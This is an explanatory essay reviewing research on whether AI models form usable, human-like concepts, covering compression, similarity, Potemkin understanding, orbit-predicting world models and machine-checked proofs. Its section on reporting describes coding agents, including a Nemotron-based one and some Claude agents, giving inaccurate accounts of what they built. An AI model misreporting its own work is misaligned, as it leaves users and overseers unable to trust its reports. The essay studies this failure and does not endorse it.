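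Thirteen models are too few to support this conclusion. With so few, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is stronger than about 0.55 in either direction. The 95% confidence interval around −0.20 runs from −0.68 to 0.39, which includes both a strong negative correlation and no correlation.

The individual scores also suggest that $\mathcal{L}$ depends heavily on a model's family. All four Gemma models have values between 2.26 and 2.47, but their MMLU scores range from 37% to 72%. The two Llama models with 8 billion parameters have much lower values, 1.32 and 1.35, and score 68% and 65% on MMLU. Some of the difference between families could come from the scale of their embeddings.

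Conklin and colleagues compared a larger set of models, 47 open models from six families, by their average score on six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. They also measured the information in each model's layers, estimating most of these measures from ordinary web text rather than the benchmark questions.

| Measure | What the layers carry information about | Correlation with performance |
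|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The text so far | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | The text that follows | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | How close the model is to optimal compression | 0.52 |
| Preference information | Whether people preferred an answer or rejected it | 0.76 |

Models therefore did better when they kept less information about the text so far relative to what they kept about the text to come. Keeping more information about the text to come did not help by itself.

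These results are compatible with the MMLU comparison. The score $\mathcal{L}$ describes how neatly a researcher's clusters fit the embeddings of about a thousand words, while Conklin and colleagues' ratio describes what a model's layers retain as it processes text. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. Even if the two measures were equivalent, 13 models would be too few to show a disagreement. Lower is better for $\mathcal{L}$ and higher is better for the ratio, so the equivalent of 0.52 would be −0.52, which is well inside the interval for the smaller study.

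Preference information has the strongest correlation, but this is also the least surprising result. Conklin and colleagues measured it by running pairs of answers through each model and estimating how much information the model's activity contained about which answer people had preferred. They point out that people often preferred the more correct answer. The measure therefore partly reflects whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones, which most exams also test.

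On separate benchmarks, closeness to optimal compression predicted performance in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not on a test of following exact instructions, such as keeping to a word count (r = 0.07). Preference information did predict performance on that test (r = 0.39).

None of this shows that a model becomes more capable by compressing its representations. Conklin and colleagues also calculated the correlations controlling for the number of parameters, but the models differ in other ways, including training data and training time. Longer training could improve both a model's compression and its exam results. More importantly, both studies correlated performance with compression, not with human-like structure.

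### Human-like similarity and learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, did compare performance with human-like structure, but in vision models. They began with a theoretical argument about a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher sees a new object that the student can't see.
2. The teacher answers questions of the form "Is it more like this familiar object or that one?"
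3. The student uses the answers to work out where the object belongs among the things it already knows.

If the two judge similarity differently, some answers will mislead the student. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proportion of comparisons on which they disagree. The answers then behave like messages sent over a noisy line that flips each bit with probability $\varepsilon$. Each answer carries at most

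$$C=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)\ \text{bits},$$

so the student needs at least $1/C$ answers for every bit it learns.

| How often teacher and student agree | Answers needed per bit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 8.4 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 30% | 8.4 |
| 10% | 1.9 |

A student who disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time learns as fast as one who agrees 90% of the time, because the first student can reverse every answer. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped relationship between how human-like a model is and how well it learns, with moderately human-like models learning worst.

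They tested this on 491 existing vision models, using over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The table shows how often the models correctly identified three kinds of difficult images, by how closely their similarities matched people's:

| Images | Five most human-like models | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that usually fool vision models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
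| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Two other ways of measuring the match gave the same order with smaller gaps. The most human-like models were also best at learning new categories from a few examples each. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that being human-like is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning efficiently and handling unfamiliar images.

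The table exaggerates the relationship because it compares only the extremes and doesn't account for some models being better overall. Across all 491 models, the correlations between these scores and a model's distance from average human likeness were between 0.17 and 0.24 when accuracy on ordinary photographs was held constant. Human likeness accounted for about a fifth of the differences between models in learning from a single example per category.

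The U shape is also weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. In the theory, the lowest point is where model and person agree on half of all comparisons, as they would if the model's similarities were unrelated to the person's. The test instead measured each model's distance from the average of the 491 models, which may not be at that point. A few unusual designs might also explain the high left-hand side. Every model in the BEiT family, for example, had very low human likeness and learned well from few examples, possibly for reasons the theory doesn't cover.

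### Training vision models on human judgements

The most direct evidence comes from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), which made existing vision models more human-like and then tested what else had changed. Vision models differ most from people in how they represent similarities within broad categories. A person knows that dogs and fish are both animals, but an ordinary image classifier may represent lizards as closer to some plants and fruits than to some other animals, because of their texture, colour or photo background.

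People's judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers used them to create a much larger set of artificial ones:

1. They took a strong vision model as a teacher and learned a simple transformation of its representations that brought its similarities closer to people's odd-one-out choices. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, where the highest achievable figure was about 67%.
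2. They had the teacher judge ten million sets of three photographs. Two photographs in each set came from one of the teacher's own clusters, and the third came from another.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

They then collected new judgements from 473 people. When the three images came from very different categories, the original models chose the same odd one out as most people 35–57% of the time, and the retrained models did so 66–69% of the time.

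The retrained models also did better at other tasks. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Another test required models to recognise new types within a category, such as poodles and German shepherds after learning "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers. All the retrained models improved on this test, and the ability it measures is close to what it means for a concept to be usable for action in new situations. On photographs chosen because they fool vision models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

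When the final version appeared in *Nature*, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that addressing the differences between people and models makes models more robust and better at generalising. However, learning from a strong teacher could help a model whether or not the teacher is human-like. To separate these effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the training with the same teacher but without the transformation based on people's judgements. Most of the improvement in learning from one example remained. The human-like teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but the difference, though statistically significant, was small.

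Human-like structure may matter more for recognising new kinds of dog. The teacher had produced the human-like judgements, yet it improved at this task when the researchers trained it on them. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a sign that the human contribution was important. But models sometimes improve when they train on their own outputs, even without new information, so a comparison with the untransformed teacher would be more convincing here too.

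Some further results help to show when this kind of training works:

- A model that learned only from the artificial judgements, starting from random weights, did almost as well as the others at recognising new members of broad categories. But when it had to tell apart a thousand kinds of object from one example each, it reached only about 27%, compared with 56% for a model of the same size that had also had ordinary training.
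- When the researchers skipped the teacher and trained models directly on people's odd-one-out judgements, the models almost always became worse at learning from one example. Those judgements cover too few images, and the models overfitted, meaning that they learned details of those images that didn't apply to others.
- SigLIP2, a newer model that was already more accurate, gained less than its predecessor. On unfamiliar versions of ordinary images, the effect was negligible or even harmful.
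- Among three classifiers that differed mainly in size, the larger ones gained more. With ten examples per category, accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points for the smallest and 8.3 for the largest.

Human-like structure therefore seems to improve generalisation in vision models, but by less than the headline results suggest. The models also need the detailed knowledge that ordinary training provides.

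### Agents that invent their own words

In vision models, it is hard to tell whether human-like structure helps because it is human-like or because it carries useful information. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, separated these by training neural networks to communicate with words of their own invention. In outline, training maximised

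$$\lambda_U\,\text{utility}+\lambda_I\,\text{informativeness}-\lambda_C\,\text{complexity}.$$

Utility is success at the current task. Informativeness doesn't depend on the task and corresponds to accuracy in the colour-naming research. Complexity means the same as it does in that research. The researchers could change each weight $\lambda$ separately.

They illustrate the difference between utility and informativeness with a passenger who has to keep an inattentive driver going straight, using only two words. The most useful pair means "straight" and "veering". Suppose anything within 10 degrees of straight ahead is acceptable and all directions are equally likely. "Straight" then covers only 20 of 360 degrees, and hearing one of the two words gives the driver an average of 0.31 bits of information about the car's direction. Words for "left" and "right" would give a full bit and help with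 many other driving tasks, but this driver couldn't tell from them whether the car is going straight.

The networks named colours, communicated about objects in photographs and worked together on a navigation task. Rewarding informativeness made them learn faster and generalise better to new kinds of input. Limiting complexity made their vocabularies more like those of human languages.

So one pressure made the networks' words more human-like, and a different one improved generalisation. This fits the argument for keeping detail for unforeseen tasks, since informative words keep distinctions that the current task doesn't reward. It gives less support to the idea that resembling human language is useful in itself. Tucker and colleagues argue that a system needs a balance of all three pressures, because informative words can still be useless for the task, as "left" and "right" are for the passenger.

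### The same picture from different networks

All these experiments compare systems that behave differently, but a stricter test of whether structure matters would use two systems with identical behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) does this with small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Plotting an internal unit's activation at every point also produces an image, which shows how the network builds up the picture.

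Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same image of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they found interesting and the software bred variations of them. Nobody had set out to make a skull. The researchers trained the second network to reproduce the image by gradient descent, the standard method. The internal units of the two networks looked completely different.

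Kumar and colleagues call the representations in the conventionally trained network "fractured", because separate mechanisms do what a single one could, and "entangled", because things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background. The Picbreeder network largely avoided both problems.

A much simpler picture shows why fracture might matter. Suppose the brightness of a point depends only on its distance from a central line. Network A computes it as $w|x|$, with one weight for both sides. Network B uses $ux$ on the right and $-vx$ on the left. If all three weights are 2, the pictures are identical. Now raise one weight in each network to 3:

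| Position $x$ | Original brightness, both networks | Network A with $w=3$ | Network B with $u=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Network A's picture becomes brighter and stays symmetrical, while only the right side of network B's picture changes. The difference also affects learning. If you retrain both networks on the right half of a brighter picture, network A also brightens the left half to match, but network B leaves it unchanged.

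Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights in their networks and looked at the resulting pictures. They report that networks closer to the unified, well-separated ideal were dramatically better at varying the underlying concepts, such as the parts of a picture that a person would want to change together. Because the two networks produced the same picture of a skull, no measure of reconstruction could have predicted this difference.

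*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can be indistinguishable by observation but differ once someone intervenes. This is true of the mushroom picker's record of colour and ring and the machine's record of colour and "odd".

The experiment is good evidence that structure can matter when two networks reconstruct a picture equally well, but it shows a difference only when somebody alters the networks. The picture already contains their output for every point on it, so the unaltered networks can't be tested on new cases. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that fractured representations also harm generalisation, creativity and continued learning in large models.

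The experiment also doesn't isolate what improved the Picbreeder network's structure. The network had a changing goal, grew from simpler networks and survived because people chose it, and any of these could be the cause. The researchers didn't compare its structure with human concepts. A well-organised representation often has parts that people can name, but it doesn't need to share human categories or judgements of what is typical.

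### How far the results apply to language models

The vision results apply least well to typicality, the structure that language models seem to lack. Vision models were already fairly good at judging similarities among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, and gained most from learning broad categories. Language models' embeddings, by contrast, match people's broad categories better than they match people's judgements of which members are typical. The vision results therefore don't show that learning typicality would help a model that already has the broad categories.

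Muttenthaler and colleagues also gave their new odd-one-out questions to two Google models that handle both language and images. The table compares the score of the stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with how often an individual person agreed with the majority of other people.

| The three images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Individual people |
|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 61.3% | 61.9% |
| From the same category | 61.3% | 65.9% |
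| Two from one category, one from another | 89.9% | 89.2% |

Gemini was about as close to the majority as a typical person on two of the three kinds of question, but fell short on distinctions within a category. It still had some room to improve on broad comparisons, because the retrained vision models matched the majority more often than individual people did on them. But Gemini had far less to gain from broad human-like structure than the original vision models did.

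Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that their method could also help with language. They argue that next-token prediction mainly rewards a model for distinguishing likely words from one another, and less for representing how those words relate to unlikely ones. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiments don't test it.

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole picture a network draws to everything a language model can say. They expect fractured representations wherever training has a single fixed objective. Language models also have a fixed training objective, but predicting text about many subjects may reward reusing one mechanism in several places, while drawing a single skull doesn't. If fracture occurs in language models, developers would be most likely to notice it when they train a model further. In one of the researchers' examples, a model that does arithmetic separately for calculus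 and physics could learn a better method for calculus but keep using the old one in physics.

A more direct approach is to build human-like similarity into a language model. Shani and colleagues mention one relevant design, the Tversky neural network of Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2026). It takes its name from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge similarity by weighing the features two things share against those that only one of them has. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

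$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A).$$

Unlike cosine similarity, this measure can depend on the order of the comparison. Suppose a robin has feathers, has a beak, flies and sings, while a penguin has feathers, has a beak and swims. If every feature counts as 1, with $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the similarity of a penguin to a robin is 1.3, but the similarity of a robin to a penguin is 0.9.

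The neural version is differentiable, so ordinary training can adjust it, and researchers can train otherwise similar models with and without it. They would still need a control like the one with the untransformed teacher, because changing how a network computes similarity also changes what else it can compute, and either change could improve the score. One suitable control would be a layer with the same number of adjustable weights and an equally flexible similarity measure that doesn't resemble people's.

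## Can models act on and explain with the concepts they have?

One way to test whether a model's concepts are usable is to give it tasks that require them and see how well it does. This is more direct than measuring its internal structure.

Such tests can measure three abilities. Suppose a model helps someone sort mushrooms, and only the poisonous ones have rings. The model applies the concept of a poisonous mushroom if it sorts new mushrooms correctly, and states the concept if it can tell the person about the rings. It reports its reasoning truthfully if it says it rejected a mushroom because of the ring and would have accepted the same mushroom without one. A model could state the rule perfectly while sorting by colour. It could also sort every mushroom correctly and give a false account of how it did so.

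### Models that define a concept but fail to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

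When a model had defined a concept correctly, it had to use it in three ways:

- Classify examples, for instance by deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- Generate examples under constraints, such as an analogy that involves friendship, uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
- Edit examples, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku or changing the payoffs of a game so that it gains or loses some property.

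The table shows how often the models got these tasks wrong:

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues published double the error rate, so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. Their overall "potemkin rate" of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong.

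In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said the word didn't rhyme. To see how common such contradictions are, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. So some failures come from using a concept inconsistently rather than from having a stable but mistaken version of it.

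Another test used questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. The grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model answers wrongly and then marks its answer as correct. They again report double the measured rate, 0.62, but their argument supports only 31% as a lower bound on errors. Some of those errors could also be slips in arithmetic or reading that have little to do with the concept.

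### What a correct definition tells us

Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to question what benchmarks can show. An exam can test people's understanding of a concept with only a few of the possible questions because people tend to misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get all their haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

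More formally, suppose an interpretation $f$ of a concept marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

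Suppose the only mistake people make about mushrooms is to think that the red ones are poisonous. Then one question, about a red mushroom without a ring, is enough to test people. A model might answer that question correctly and still guess about every other mushroom, because its possible mistakes, $\mathcal{F}_l$, need not be the same as ours. In that case, the test would not be valid for the model.

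This reasoning is sound, but a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that students can memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. Similarly, someone can read a field guide and still pick the wrong mushrooms. The post also criticises the researchers for doubling some rates, but it wrongly halves the generation and editing figures, which they had not doubled.

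Its most important objection is that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human baseline. They give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. Some of the tasks are hard. One asks for a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, and an exact number of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A person could understand that concept well and still make a mistake in the table. Another task uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. When they disagreed, a model could be marked wrong for giving the same answer as one of the psychologists.

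Mancoridis and colleagues also tried requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and found that performance on further questions was only modestly better. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model also answered ten more questions. If this means getting all ten right, a model that is right 95% of the time on each question would pass only about 60% of the time.

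The study is therefore good evidence that a correct definition from these models was a poor guide to whether they could use the concept, but weaker evidence that they lacked the concept. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects more generally to treating cognitive abilities as all-or-nothing, since people also have them to different degrees.

### Newer models and simple reminders

A follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), retested GPT-4o along with newer models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It covered ten models and 491 concepts. Each model had to produce a valid or invalid example of a concept and then judge whether its example was valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones. Averaged together, these results are about as inconsistent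 as those of the 2025 models, though the concepts were different.

Models did much worse on some changes to a question. When they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

A consistent model can still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these consistency scores with how often models repeated mistakes that doctors had identified in medical answers, and found that the more consistent models repeated more of them. Similarly, a model that always treats red mushrooms as poisonous and all others as safe is perfectly consistent, but someone who relies on it will throw away edible mushrooms and may eat deadly ones.

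A model sometimes has what it needs to apply a concept but doesn't use it. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested small open models on stories about what people know. For example, a trader has hidden poisonous mushrooms beneath edible ones, and a customer sees only the top layer. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4% of questions like "Does the customer know about the poison?" but only 28.9% of questions like "Will she buy the basket?", even though the second kind had only two possible answers.

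Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model must have been making a systematic mistake, perhaps predicting what someone who had read the whole story would do. When the researchers reminded it of what the character believed, its accuracy rose to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with brief retraining on a related question raised accuracy to 69.7%. Other attempts to help had mixed effects. Giving the model a solved example improved its predictions of behaviour but reduced its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

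Some of the gap between stating a concept and applying it therefore depends on how people ask. But a concept that a model applies only after a reminder is less usable than one it applies without a reminder, because the user has to know which reminder to give.

### Predicting orbits without finding the law of gravity

Tests of definitions measure what a model can do with concepts that people have already named. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model develops a useful concept of its own when it learns to predict. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, using planets' positions as tokens and having the model predict the next ones. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

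In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well. He described each one as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers many other situations:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

Here $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's account. Their method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalises from a few examples:

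1. Choose the facts that should matter, called the state. For orbits, these are the planets' masses and their relative positions and velocities.
2. Create many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state. For orbits, there were 100 datasets with 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Have every copy predict outputs for new inputs.
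5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions, and inputs with different states get different ones.

In a simpler case from the same study, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on the second square. The researchers randomly label each square 0 or 1 and fine-tune the model on some sequences, each with the label of its final square. If the model keeps track of the counter's square, it should give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label.

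Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after input $x$, and $m_D(x)$ the prediction of the copy trained on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{respecting state}=P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{distinguishing state}=P\big(m_D(x)\ne m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big).$$

A model needs to both respect state and distinguish it, because a model that gives every input the same label respects state perfectly without distinguishing anything. Two different squares will often share a label by chance, so Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, even though its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

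The orbit model did badly on the version of this test for continuous quantities. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that described its predictions. For five sets of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A simple method with direct access to the true state led to the correct law every time.

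### Why good predictions can come with poor explanations

Training rewarded the orbit model for predicting a planet's next position. The model could do this by extending the planet's path so far, without calculating any forces.

The difference shows up in what-if questions. A planet on a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a star of mass $M$ moves at speed $v$, where $v^2=GM/r$. To escape from a star, a planet at that distance needs a speed whose square is $2G/r$ times the star's mass. Suppose the star suddenly lost half its mass. The square of the escape speed would become

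$$\frac{2G}{r}\cdot\frac{M}{2}=\frac{GM}{r}=v^2.$$

The planet would already be moving at exactly escape velocity, so it would never return. Someone who only extrapolated its past path would predict another orbit. Stars kept their mass in all the training data, so training did not require the model to handle this question.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained models on the moves of millions of games and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The models also tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. An ideal predictor would distinguish these boards, because they can lead to different moves later. So even if an ideal predictor must track causes, a real network may predict almost perfectly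 without doing so.

The probe doesn't capture everything useful that a model learns in pretraining, though. On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored no better than an untrained one at respecting state, and worse at distinguishing it. But when both had to learn to tell which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%.

### Was the law missing or did the test destroy it?

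In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged what the orbit model had learned. They repeated the experiment without changing the model, instead fitting a weighted sum of its internal activity to the true forces. On unfamiliar solar systems, the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model. The same method applied directly to the planets' positions gave only 0.45, so some of the accuracy came from the model's own processing. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's information about speed and distance, which are needed to apply Newton's law, but left its information about mass intact.

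They blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass. That can explain the poor results for our own solar system, but not the strange formulas, which Vafa and colleagues got after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. The new formula is also only roughly Newton's. It contains a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term, and the predicted forces were off by about 25% on average.

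Both findings could be right, because the model may contain most of the information needed to calculate forces but not use it when learning a new task. A physicist could then extract a useful concept from the model that the model itself could make little use of.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, place more of the blame on the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated embeddings, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use:

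| Past positions available | Fit to the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | Fit to the force ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

When given a long history, the model represented orbits much as Kepler did, but with a short one it represented forces, as Newton did. The model with the long history predicted better because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so selecting a model by its predictions would give a worse basis for explanation in this case.

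Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every star the same mass. The force then depends only on the planet's position, and two positions are enough to work out the next. If masses vary, as they did in the original study, a model needs a longer history to infer the mass, so shortening its memory wouldn't work as well.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times. The models had to fill in the missing forces, and mostly did poorly. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. To recognise the law, a model had to notice that multiplying each number by the squared distance from the sun gave almost the same result every time. The test was small and the models are now well over a year old,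 but they clearly failed to apply a concept they could state.

### Proofs and long projects in 2026

What models achieved in 2026 is strong evidence that they can do more than recite definitions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how its model Claude, working largely autonomously, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that took months to verify. Claude had to rewrite the mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

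Dozens of agents shared the work. They posted theorem statements to a common graph that showed which results depended on which others, and added proofs as the system accepted them. The project contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's technical report. The proof relies on only three standard axioms, and two independent programs checked it. This was also a very long software project, in which a definition written one day had to work with code that other agents wrote days later.

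Formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean requires being able to use concepts, not only define them, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. But Wiles had already found the main ideas. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

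Models have also produced new mathematics. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The model failed but, in the process, improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of these zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Because the improved bound was new, the model can't have copied it from its training data.

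These results show that models can apply abstract concepts in new situations, at least in mathematics, where people or programs can check their work. The checking matters a great deal. Suppose a model gets a difficult step right only one time in ten. In a test with a single attempt, it looks incompetent. If it can make 50 independent attempts and a checker rejects the bad ones, the chance of at least one success is

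$$1-0.9^{50}\approx 99.5\%.$$

So a model could often misuse concepts in a test like the one with haiku and payoffs and still prove important theorems. That ability helps much less in the unfamiliar wood, where the mushroom picker discovers a mistake only after eating the mushroom.

The proofs are weaker evidence that models can explain. People won't read 13 million lines of code to learn why Fermat's Last Theorem is true. A proof can establish that something is true without giving people a concept they can use elsewhere. We can test whether it gives them one by seeing what they can do after studying it, as with the chess concepts taught to grandmasters.

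They also can't show what next-token prediction achieves by itself, because the models behind them had further training, including reinforcement learning. This training could have created new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues for the second. Even if that is right, the finished systems' success came from more than compression of text.

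### Reporting what a model actually did

To find out whether a model's explanation accurately describes its reasoning, researchers need to check the explanation against the model's behavior. If the explanation cites a mushroom's ring as the reason for rejecting it, they can remove the ring from the input and see whether the verdict changes. A correct verdict with a plausible explanation isn't enough, because the model could have relied on something else and generated the explanation afterwards.

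Mancoridis and Hitzig tested a related skill by having models audit their own explanations. In one version, a model had to give a correct answer with a deliberately flawed reason, then judge that reason in a separate conversation. The average score was 0.58, where 0 is again chance. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at this. GPT-5 may have missed the flaws, or the reasons it wrote may not have been flawed. A model that passes has shown only that it can tell whether a reason supports an answer, and it may not have used that reason to reach the answer.

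Coding agents provide a more direct comparison, because their work leaves a record. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) studied agents that rebuild existing apps. In one trial, an agent running on a Nemotron model reported that its database design contained eight data models, when it had built 14. The same list of eight appeared in the agent's earlier notes on the original app, so it seems to have copied that list instead of checking what it had built. It had done more than it reported, so it wasn't trying to look good. The study found unreliable reports from Claude agents too. An agent can check a report about finished work by opening a file, but a model has no such file showing which concept it used in its reasoning.

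A model's answer can also depend on when it is asked. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) describes cases in which a model had written only the first tenth of its reasoning. If it continued freely, it reached the right answer, but if the researchers made it answer immediately, it often gave a partial result or got a sign wrong. The paper interprets this as the model having the answer before it can state it, but the model may instead have needed the rest of the reasoning to work the answer out. Either way, the answer a model gives when interrupted can be a misleading guide to the one it would have reached.

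*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models so that their behaviour matches their own descriptions of it. Such training could make a model's reports more accurate, or change its behaviour to fit reports that were originally false. Either would be an improvement for someone relying on the model, provided the match holds in situations the training didn't cover. For example, if a model's description of its behaviour includes checking for rings, its owner needs it to check for them in a new wood too.

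## What the comparison says about whether models understand

Someone who reads that a model's embeddings barely separate typical birds from atypical ones may conclude that the model doesn't understand what a bird is. The full argument has an extra premise in the middle:

1. Language models' concepts have a different structure from human concepts.
2. Understanding requires human-like concepts.
3. Therefore language models don't understand.

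Shani and colleagues don't defend the middle premise, and they offer their measures only as a proxy for where people and models differ. The claim about structure is also less certain, because models may contain information about typicality that embeddings don't reveal. Even if models' concepts are very different from ours, we can't conclude anything about understanding without the middle premise.

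### Does understanding require human-like concepts?

Understanding is usually harder to get than knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that you can know it is raining just by opening your eyes, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. The things people try to understand tend to have many connected parts.

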